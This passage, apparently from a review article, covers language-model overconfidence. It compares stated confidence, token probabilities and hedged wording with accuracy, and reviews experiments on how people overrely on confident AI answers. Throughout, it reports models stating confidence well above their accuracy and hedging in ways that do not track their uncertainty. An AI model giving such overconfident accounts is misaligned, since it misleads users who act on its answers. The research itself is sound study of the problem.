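| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 19.2 points | 60.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 8.5 points | 62.5 points |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 12.5 points | 70.7 points |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same answers. The most striking case was Llama-3.2-3B, whose token probabilities roughly matched its accuracy while its stated confidence was far too high. The pattern held when the models gave their confidence as a percentage instead of a decimal. On easier tests, stated confidence and token probability usually had similar calibration errors, with either one sometimes larger.

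Older and larger models had a similar problem. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) tested models including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 on 2,487 US medical exam questions. All of them typically stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, but their token probabilities were more likely to exceed 80% when they were right.

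*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, on newly generated reasoning questions. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20% to 60%. People who answered a sample of the same questions expected to get 70% right and got 66%. Average confidence was very similar across the models even though their accuracy differed widely, so a user couldn't have used confidence to choose between them.

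How overconfident a model looks depends partly on how hard the test is. A model that gives 85% confidence for every answer is overconfident on a test where it gets 60% right and underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in 11 models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. Overall, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, but they were overconfident on logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on school-level science and reading questions.

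To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and current age and had them guess the person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chances came from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' stated chance averaged 34%, while the true chance was about 10%.

MMLU-Pro is very hard for small models, so difficulty probably explains some of the gap that Karmakar and Chatterjee measured. It can't explain the whole gap, because token probabilities on the same questions were much closer to the truth in most of the five models.

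### A better result for stated confidence

Stated confidence did far better in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026), a comparison of methods that need no extra training. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues gave the same trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and kept 99 of them after checking the answer key. The figures below measure discrimination, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

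| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated with the answer | 96% | 94% |
| P(True), asked afterwards | 92% | 96% |
| Agreement with three more answers | 77% | 79% |

Agreement did worst, partly because three extra answers allow only four possible scores, which leads to many ties. A more serious problem is that a model can make the same mistake every time. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer. Asking a model the same question again therefore can't detect errors it makes consistently, though it can show when its answers vary.

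The stated numbers also depended on the wording of the question. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the P(True) question without changing its meaning, 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold in one direction or the other. A company that hides answers below 80% would therefore hide some because of how it worded its prompt.

The answer key was wrong or too strict in several places. Before the researchers corrected it, DeepSeek appeared to get 86% right and Sonnet 88%; afterwards the figures were 91% and 92%. If the key marks a right answer as wrong, a model that was justifiably sure of it looks overconfident, so studies that don't check their keys may exaggerate overconfidence. The two models made only 17 errors between them, so the discrimination figures could change quite a bit in a larger study. The questions were also easy for these models, and overconfidence tends to be worst on hard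 questions.

### Do hedges reflect uncertainty?

People using a chatbot seldom see a percentage. They see sentences, and Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether the wording of those sentences is faithful to the model's internal uncertainty. They broke each response into separate claims and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate how decisively it made each one. They then compared that rating with the model's agreement with itself over 20 further responses:

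faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and agreement

The plain sentence about Sydney has a decisiveness of 1.0 and an agreement of 0.6, a gap of 0.4, so its faithfulness is 0.6. If the model had written "It's probably Sydney" and that wording were rated 0.6 for decisiveness, its faithfulness would be 1. The answer "Australia is in the southern hemisphere and its capital is Sydney" makes two claims. If the model always repeats the first, the gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the score is 0.8.

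To score a model on a whole test, the researchers sort its responses into ten bands by agreement and weight each band equally. Otherwise, a model whose answers nearly always agreed with each other would do well just by sounding certain. With equal weights, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its score in each band equals the agreement in that band.

Without instructions about uncertainty, the 16 models had average faithfulness scores between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten tests, and they often sounded almost completely decisive when agreement among their answers was low. Simple instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 when the best instruction was used for each test. The paper's own method, which gives a model longer instructions to reflect on how sure it is, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the resulting answers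 to those from a basic instruction 83% of the time.

However, a better score doesn't prove that a model is hedging the right claims. By the same arithmetic, a model that sounded half-sure about everything would score 0.75, well above what any of the simple instructions achieved, but a reader would learn nothing from its hedges. Liu and colleagues also checked whether models sounded more decisive on tests where their answers were more consistent, and found a significant relationship in only two of the 16.

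A firmly worded false answer can be faithful, so improving calibration can reduce faithfulness. In four of the models, two existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy lowered faithfulness from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29.

All of this assumes that models and readers mean the same thing by a hedge. A model might use "perhaps" for claims it almost always repeats, and a reader who learned this could adjust. Liu and Cohan tested this in May 2026 with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they averaged the model's agreement over all sentences containing it, then checked whether the average stayed the same across 11 datasets.

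The same hedge often reflected different levels of agreement in different datasets. For GPT-5, a hedge's average agreement in one dataset differed from the agreement behind new sentences by 0.11 when they came from the same dataset and by 0.26 when they came from others. A reader who learned what GPT-5 meant by "probably" on one kind of question would be misled on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hedges were more consistent, with gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, but different hedges reflected similar levels of agreement. Within a typical dataset, their averages varied by only about 8% of the mean.

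Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the markers. When Liu and Cohan removed it, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was unaffected. So a reader can learn something from whether these models hedge at all, but much less from which hedge they choose. Reflective instructions like *MetaFaith*'s made the hedges even less distinct in all four models tested with them, which suggests that some of the gain in faithfulness comes from hedging more rather than more precisely.

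### Before and after a task

People usually estimate their test scores more accurately after taking the test than before. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether chatbots do too. In three of its five studies, people and chatbots estimated how many answers they would get right, did the task without learning the results, and then estimated again. The table shows the averages for a game like Pictionary, with 20 sketches to identify, and for a trivia game with 22 two-option questions that were hard to look up.

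| Task | Player | Right answers | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Trivia | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Trivia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
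| Trivia | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

In the result that made the news, Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 and then raised its estimate of its score to 14. In Carnegie Mellon University's article on the research, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel reported that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations.

The trivia game doesn't fit that summary. Both Claude models made better estimates afterwards, while people became so pessimistic that they expected to do worse than guessing. People's confidence also didn't separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Their discrimination was 50%, the level expected by chance, compared with 65% for Sonnet. In the last study, which used questions about an unnamed university, estimates by people and Haiku improved slightly, while those by ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet got worse.

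Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on their experience of doing a task, such as how hard it was to recall a fact, and that chatbots have no such experience. The sketch results support this idea better than the trivia results do. The chatbots all date from 2023 to early 2025, and they differed from each other as much as they differed from people.

### Where newer models have improved

The best models of 2026 are much better at putting a number on their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some were spatial puzzles or long calculations. Others asked for an exact word from a well-known book, or for something only a person who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

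A player who guessed every answer and always gave 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model released around the same time as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.367.

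Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly tied with the volunteer on Brier score, but this seems to be largely because Gemini got more questions right, which also improves the score. Someone who stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question would score accuracy × (1 − accuracy). That is 0.143 for Gemini, which got 82.7% right, and 0.208 for the volunteer, who got 70.5% right. Compared with that baseline, varying confidence from question to question improved Gemini's score by about 0.04 and the volunteer's by about 0.10, though this comparison includes only one person.

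More reasoning seems to help. GPT-5 scored 0.141 on low reasoning effort and about 0.12 on standard or high. Model size can't explain the difference, because the underlying model was the same. In the life-expectancy task used by Michael and colleagues, models sold as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15 for the others, but some of the others were also much smaller or older.

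When newer models judge other texts, their stated confidence may also match their verdicts better. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found this for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with the models they replaced.

Progress is uneven even among the leading companies. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit of AI agents that answer questions, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90–100% for almost every answer. In one condition, it gave 123 answers in that range, with an average confidence of 98.5%, and 83% of them were right. When the relevant evidence was buried, it rated only five answers below 90%, and four of those were wrong. Its lower ratings may therefore be a useful warning of errors, though five answers are too few to be sure. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence ratings more widely across the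 scale.

These improvements are in the numbers that models give when asked for them. A user who doesn't ask has only the wording to go by, and Liu and Cohan found that some models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used hedges that were unstable or hard to tell apart.

### Does preference training cause overconfidence?

The leading explanation for models' confident tone is that people preferred it during training. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023. Without special instructions, only 5% of the models' answers contained a hedge (a word or phrase expressing doubt) or a booster (one expressing certainty). When asked to include such words, the models used boosters more often than hedges. Of the boosted answers, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of the hedged answers, so the words did carry some information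 about accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues then compared models from different stages of training and examined the human ratings used to train them. They traced the overconfidence mainly to preference training and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. This fits the negative scores that reward models gave to hedged statements. However, the ratings were collected for other purposes, so they can't fully isolate the effect of tone. Raters may have marked hedged answers down for being vaguer or less helpful.

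Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence on reward models by attaching different confidence scores to identical answers. One copy had a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when human raters had rejected the answer.

Leng and colleagues also compared two models before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence was spread over the scale before training and bunched near the top afterwards. In further experiments, training with an ordinary reward model generally made answers more accurate but worsened calibration and discrimination. Calibration improved when they corrected the reward model's bias and left the prompts the same, which is the strongest evidence that the reward itself matters.

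The evidence is weaker for the first and last steps of this argument. Reward models' training data rarely included confidence scores, so raters can't have directly taught them to prefer a score of 9 to a score of 2. The reward models may have generalised from a dislike of hedging, but nobody has shown this. The models in these training experiments also had only 7 or 8 billion weights. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, still cites this work as evidence that reinforcement learning can harm calibration.

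Some results in *MetaFaith* don't fit a simple version of the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were slightly more faithful after being turned into assistants than before (0.52 against 0.47, and 0.51 against 0.45). In the 8-billion-weight Tulu 3 model, which the researchers tested at successive stages of training, faithfulness without special instructions was 0.40 both before and after preference training. These figures suggest that much of the mismatch between wording and uncertainty was there before preference training began. They don't contradict Leng and colleagues, who measured calibration rather than faithfulness.

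Overconfidence could also have other causes. Models learn from writing that is full of confident statements, and common tests give a lucky guess a higher score than an admission of ignorance. Noise contributes too, since a model that can't tell hard questions from easy ones will be overconfident on the hard ones whatever its training rewarded. Preference training is an established cause of overconfidence in small models from 2024, but how much it contributes in the largest models of 2026 is therefore unknown. A company's training also doesn't have to produce overconfidence, since Google released one of the two best-scoring models in *ConfidenceBench* as well as the worst.

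## How people respond to confident and hedged answers from AI

A chatbot that sounds too confident misinforms people only if they believe it. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists expressions of certainty among its causes, along with human-like language and models' tendency to agree with their users. The paper defines overreliance by people's behavior rather than their feelings, so someone who distrusts chatbots may still overrely on one by using a wrong answer to save time.

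### Accepting wrong answers

Following an AI's advice is sensible if the AI is usually right, which makes it hard to tell reasonable trust from overreliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) avoided this problem by using questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so language models tend to make them up.

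Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know". Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, and in Study 4 its answer appeared whether or not they asked. Some groups earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
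|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When people weren't paid for accuracy, access to the AI cut the overall share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must therefore have given the AI's wrong answer when they had, or could have reached, the right one. Study 2 also measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it among people who weren't paid for accuracy.

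Payment made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. They also got more answers right when they had the AI, and in Studies 3 and 4 they said "I don't know" more often. But even with payment, people with the AI said it far less often than people without it.

Participants' reluctance to say "I don't know" cost them money. In Study 2, paid participants with the AI got 17% of the questions right and 81% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 38 cents over six questions. Those without the AI lost about 8 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

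Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions to make the AI fail, so these experiments don't show that AI makes people less accurate in general. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. A participant who expected similar performance had some reason to follow the advice. The experiments also varied access to the AI, but no group saw a hedged version of the same wrong answers, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the AI sounding sure and how much from its giving an answer at all.

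Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found a similar pattern in experiments on what they call "cognitive surrender", which Tangermann describes in *Just Giving Up*. Shaw and Nave secretly varied the AI's accuracy, according to Marcoccia and colleagues, and people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

### Noticing that an assistant is unreliable

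Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people lose trust in an assistant that keeps misleading them. They used two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts that were hard enough that people in a trial run got only 47% right.

Participants first answered 30 questions alone. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one argued for each half the time. The fifth conversation tested how much influence the assistant still had.

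When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive without feedback, so four misleading conversations in a row had not made people more cautious.

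Participants relied heavily on the assistants from the start, and relied on them less only after seeing evidence of errors. Arguing for the truth gave the assistants little advantage, except when participants were already very confident in their own answers, presumably because those participants knew enough to spot a bad argument.

The result resembles what Sah and colleagues found with fictional human advisers, whose overconfidence no longer helped them once people could see their errors. But when Jones and colleagues compared human and AI advisers directly, in an experiment with feedback, participants followed the AI advisers more often (83% against 65%). A good track record also helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

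Outside a laboratory, people rarely learn whether an AI's answer was right. Someone who asks a chatbot why a medieval king lost a battle, for example, will probably never find out. Readers have to judge most answers from the text alone.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

To measure how well people can judge a model's answers, Steyvers and colleagues showed participants questions along with the model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was right. Participants never saw the model's token probabilities, which the researchers used as its internal confidence. In one illustration, the model's confidence in its answer is 46%, while a reader of the explanation gives the answer a 95% chance of being right.

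The researchers define two gaps between the model's confidence and the reader's:

- The calibration gap is how much worse the reader's confidence matches the model's actual accuracy than the model's own confidence does.
- The discrimination gap is how much worse the reader's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Closing one gap doesn't necessarily close the other, since a reader can be well calibrated overall and still not know which answers to doubt.

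Both gaps were large for the models tested, which are all now outdated. On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The table shows discrimination, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

So the models' token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, and very little of it reached the reader.

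To test whether wording could convey more of the models' confidence, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. Readers were least confident in the "not sure" answers and most confident in the "sure" ones. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low token probability. Both gaps were much smaller in this subset.

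This was a simulation, since no participant read a full set of matched explanations. The hedging also didn't lead to better decisions. When participants had to choose an answer themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The hedges showed participants which answers were doubtful, but they could do little with that information because they didn't know enough to find better answers, had only four options, and couldn't look anything up.

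### From "maybe" to "certain"

Other experiments let people check an AI's answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave participants a hard geography question and only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely". Participants chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer later. They never saw the AI's answer, so they could judge its reliability only from the opening words.

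Zhou and colleagues had already measured reliance on individual English phrases in 2024, in a similar trivia task. Some of the results were:

| Beginning of the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

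All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little, such as the one between "I am sure it's" (84%) and "I'm sure it's" (88%). But the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" is 28 points. A model that uses the two interchangeably could change what readers do even when its uncertainty stays the same.

Rathi and colleagues asked whether these reactions carry over to other languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, and gave every participant 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. They also looked at how often GPT-4o used boosters on wrong answers to exam questions, and multiplied the two rates:

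overreliance risk = reliance on boosted answers × share of boosted answers that are wrong

| Language | Reliance on boosted answers | GPT-4o's boosted answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The risk was higher for weaker models. For Llama 3.1 8B it ran from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese.

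GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, and more than half of the confidence expressions it produced in Japanese were weak ones. This hedging may have protected Japanese readers less than expected, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer when they read it in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues describe them as discounting the hedges.

Discounting hedges may be reasonable in Japanese. Speakers routinely hedge claims they are fairly sure of, so a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt. But when a model uses the same words to express real doubt, this habit leads people to underestimate its uncertainty.

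People also relied on plain assertions ("The answer is") even more than on boosted ones ("I'm sure it's"). Plain assertions therefore seem to be the stronger confidence cue, perhaps because saying "I'm sure" raises the possibility that the speaker isn't. Chatbots mostly write plain assertions, and Rathi and colleagues had to prompt their models to include confidence expressions at all, so boosted answers alone can't show the full risk of ordinary use. The risk figures are also rough because the reliance rates come from geography trivia and the error rates from exam questions.

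### What "likely" means to different readers

Rathi and colleagues also had three people per language sort GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong. The majority rated the English "It is likely" as moderate but its usual German translation, "Es ist wahrscheinlich", as weak. In German, the moderate rating went to "sehr wahrscheinlich" ("very likely"). Most raters classed the French and German equivalents of "I think" as moderate and the common Japanese equivalent as weak. A model that learned to hedge well in English and then translated its hedges word for word would therefore express a different level of confidence in other languages.

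Raters working in the same language also disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.45 in English, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin. They mostly agreed on which expressions were weak, and disagreed most about the line between moderate and strong confidence.

Differences in how people interpret hedged answers can affect what they do. Suppose a model says a mushroom is "likely" safe to eat. One reader takes that as a 65% chance and throws the mushroom away, while another takes it as 95% and cooks it. If the model's "likely" answers are right 80% of the time, it may be well calibrated on average and still mislead both readers.

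Percentages are less ambiguous, but people still have to decide whether a number is high. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that some researchers have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. In their own experiment, they used the labels "high", "medium" and "low" instead.

### Length, detail and conversation

A confident answer may also be long, detailed and friendly, so experimenters have to vary these features separately to find out which ones persuade people. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest replies, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. The extra length raised readers' trust but didn't make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination, the measure of this ability, was 54%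 for the long explanations and 57% for the shortest replies.

Jones and colleagues compared full conversations to a one-line hint that named one option as the correct answer, whether or not it was. Although the hint was an unhedged assertion, the conversations were substantially more persuasive. Their extra influence must have come from something other than a firm tone, such as the reasons the assistant gave or its replies to objections. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so it may not have caused the persuasion.

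Participants who scored high on need for cognition resisted the assistants best. In Price and Stone's study, by contrast, high-scoring students showed signs of a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser. One possible reason is that the assistants gave arguments that participants could examine, while the advisers gave only numbers.

Detail can also protect people, if they can check it against something they know. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and an AI picks one from 24 similar pieces and places it on a board the person can't see. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1 and decided whether to accept its latest move or do something else, such as ask it to check.

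With GPT-4.1's original messages, participants couldn't tell wrong moves from right ones, accepting 78% and 79% of them respectively. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece GPT-4.1 had placed, acceptance of wrong moves fell to 57% and acceptance of right moves hardly changed. The AI sounded equally confident in both conditions (about 86 out of 100). Participants did better because they could compare the description with what the person had asked for.

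### When hedges help

Poelitz and colleagues then added hedges to the descriptions in two ways. One group of participants saw hedges on about half of the wrong moves and on none of the correct ones. The researchers placed these hedges themselves using their knowledge of which moves were wrong, which no real system would have. Another group saw hedges wherever GPT-4.1's uncertainty was high. The researchers measured that uncertainty by separately asking the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one.

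The last column below shows an estimate of how often participants either accepted a right move or did not accept a wrong one, given that 36% of the moves were right.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Sensible responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| With description and hedges on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
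| With description and hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

Well-placed hedges worked about as well as letting participants see the board. They reduced acceptance of the wrong moves they marked from 59% to 34%. The model's own hedges worked no better than a description with no hedges. Acceptance of the wrong moves they marked fell from 57% to 41%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the model hedged right moves by mistake, acceptance of those moves fell from 87% to 49%. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 13 such moves and the researchers didn't test the difference.

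The model's hedges were a weak sign of error. Of the hedged moves, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all the moves. A hedge therefore multiplied the odds that a move was wrong by only about 1.3 (the likelihood ratio). It should barely have changed participants' estimates, but they reacted much more strongly. When a correct move was hedged, their average estimate that it was correct fell from 82 out of 100 to 59.

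Missing hedges may also mislead people. When the model made an error without hedging, acceptance rose from 56% to 62%. This small increase is what one would expect if people who have seen a model hedge take an unhedged answer as a sign of certainty.

A warning attached to every answer can't show which answers are less reliable than others. Major AI platforms all warn users that their models can make mistakes, but *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) observes that users often accept incorrect answers without evaluating them critically.

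Fregosi and colleagues also found that the effect of confidence labels depended on which answers they were attached to. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI with a confidence label, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. The label matched the advice in eight puzzles (high confidence when it was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed in seven, and was "medium" in the other five.

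Advice with fitting labels raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with misleading labels raised it by only 2. When participants had the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, the ratio of switching to keeping their answer was 0.46 if the AI was confident and 0.14 if it was unsure. When participants had a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, the ratio of rejecting to accepting its advice was about 0.5 if the AI was confident and 6 if it was unsure, so they mostly ignored right advice that came with low confidence.

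Hedging a right answer can therefore do a lot of harm, particularly to people who know little, because anyone who doesn't already have the right answer loses by ignoring right advice. Wrong advice can only make results worse for people who already have the right answer, and in a pilot study for this experiment, people working alone solved only about 26% of the puzzles.

People can underuse advice even when they have good reason to follow it. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which Zonca and colleagues gave 89 participants seven artificial advisers, each with a different profile. The participants adapted to the advisers but used their advice less than they could have. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer, although moving halfway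 would have made them more accurate. This seems at odds with Marcoccia and colleagues' own results, but their participants often had no answer of their own to defend.

### Hedges that prompt people to check

The puzzle experiments suggest that a badly placed hedge is useless or harmful, but an older experiment complicates that conclusion. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to its sources. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong.

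People who saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. A follow-up analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

A hedge that carries no information probably made people more accurate by sending them to other sources. Someone who opens a link after reading "I'm not sure" can correct a wrong answer or confirm a right one, so even a misplaced hedge only wastes some time. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, participants couldn't look anything up, so when a misplaced hedge made them doubt a right move, they had no way to confirm it. If this explanation is correct, the same hedge could help people using a search engine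 and harm people using an app that gives a quick answer with no sources.

The best amount of hedging is unclear. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee tested three levels of verbal uncertainty in a task based on the word game Codenames. Medium uncertainty did better than high or low uncertainty on every measure, whether or not the AI was accurate, perhaps because a moderate tone keeps people engaged and alert. But users could learn to ignore a model that always sounds moderately unsure.

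Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid hedges. In the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, participants rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from 1 to 4. Confident advice averaged 2.48 and unsure advice 1.87. Advice with fitting confidence labels averaged 2.21 and advice with misleading ones 2.09, so sounding sure raised the AI's usefulness ratings more than expressing the right amount of confidence did.

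### Learning what a model's confidence is worth

A user who sees enough outcomes might learn to correct for a model's overconfidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people and an imaginary AI that judged which colour of moving dots was the most numerous. On each of 50 trials, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, guessed whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. The AI was right half the time. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants guess.

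Each participant saw one of four patterns of confidence. The "typical" values below are medians.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

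People learned to correct almost completely for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence. Participants using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model of how a person turns the AI's stated confidence into a belief about its accuracy:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of stated confidence

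Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 50% has log-odds of 0 and 90% has log-odds of about 2.2. The researchers estimated that the average participant began with a baseline trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69. Such a person treats a stated confidence of 50% as 65%, 90% as 89%, and 10% as 29%. At first, then, people trusted the AI's unsure answers more than its stated confidence implied.

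After each outcome, the person adjusts their baseline trust and sensitivity in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. Suppose the AI says "90%" and is wrong. The person had expected it to be right with a probability of 0.89, so the prediction error is −0.89. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.1, baseline trust falls from 0.60 to 0.51, and sensitivity falls from 0.69 to 0.49 because the misleading confidence was so high. The next time the AI says "90%", the person will expect it to be right with a probability of about 0.83. Repeated errors at high confidence lower this expectation further.

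The reversed AI was much harder to learn because participants had to accept that high confidence meant a wrong answer. By the researchers' criterion, 44% of participants in this group failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed mostly ended up ignoring the AI's confidence, with a sensitivity near zero. Participants therefore found it easier to adjust or abandon the confidence heuristic than to reverse it.

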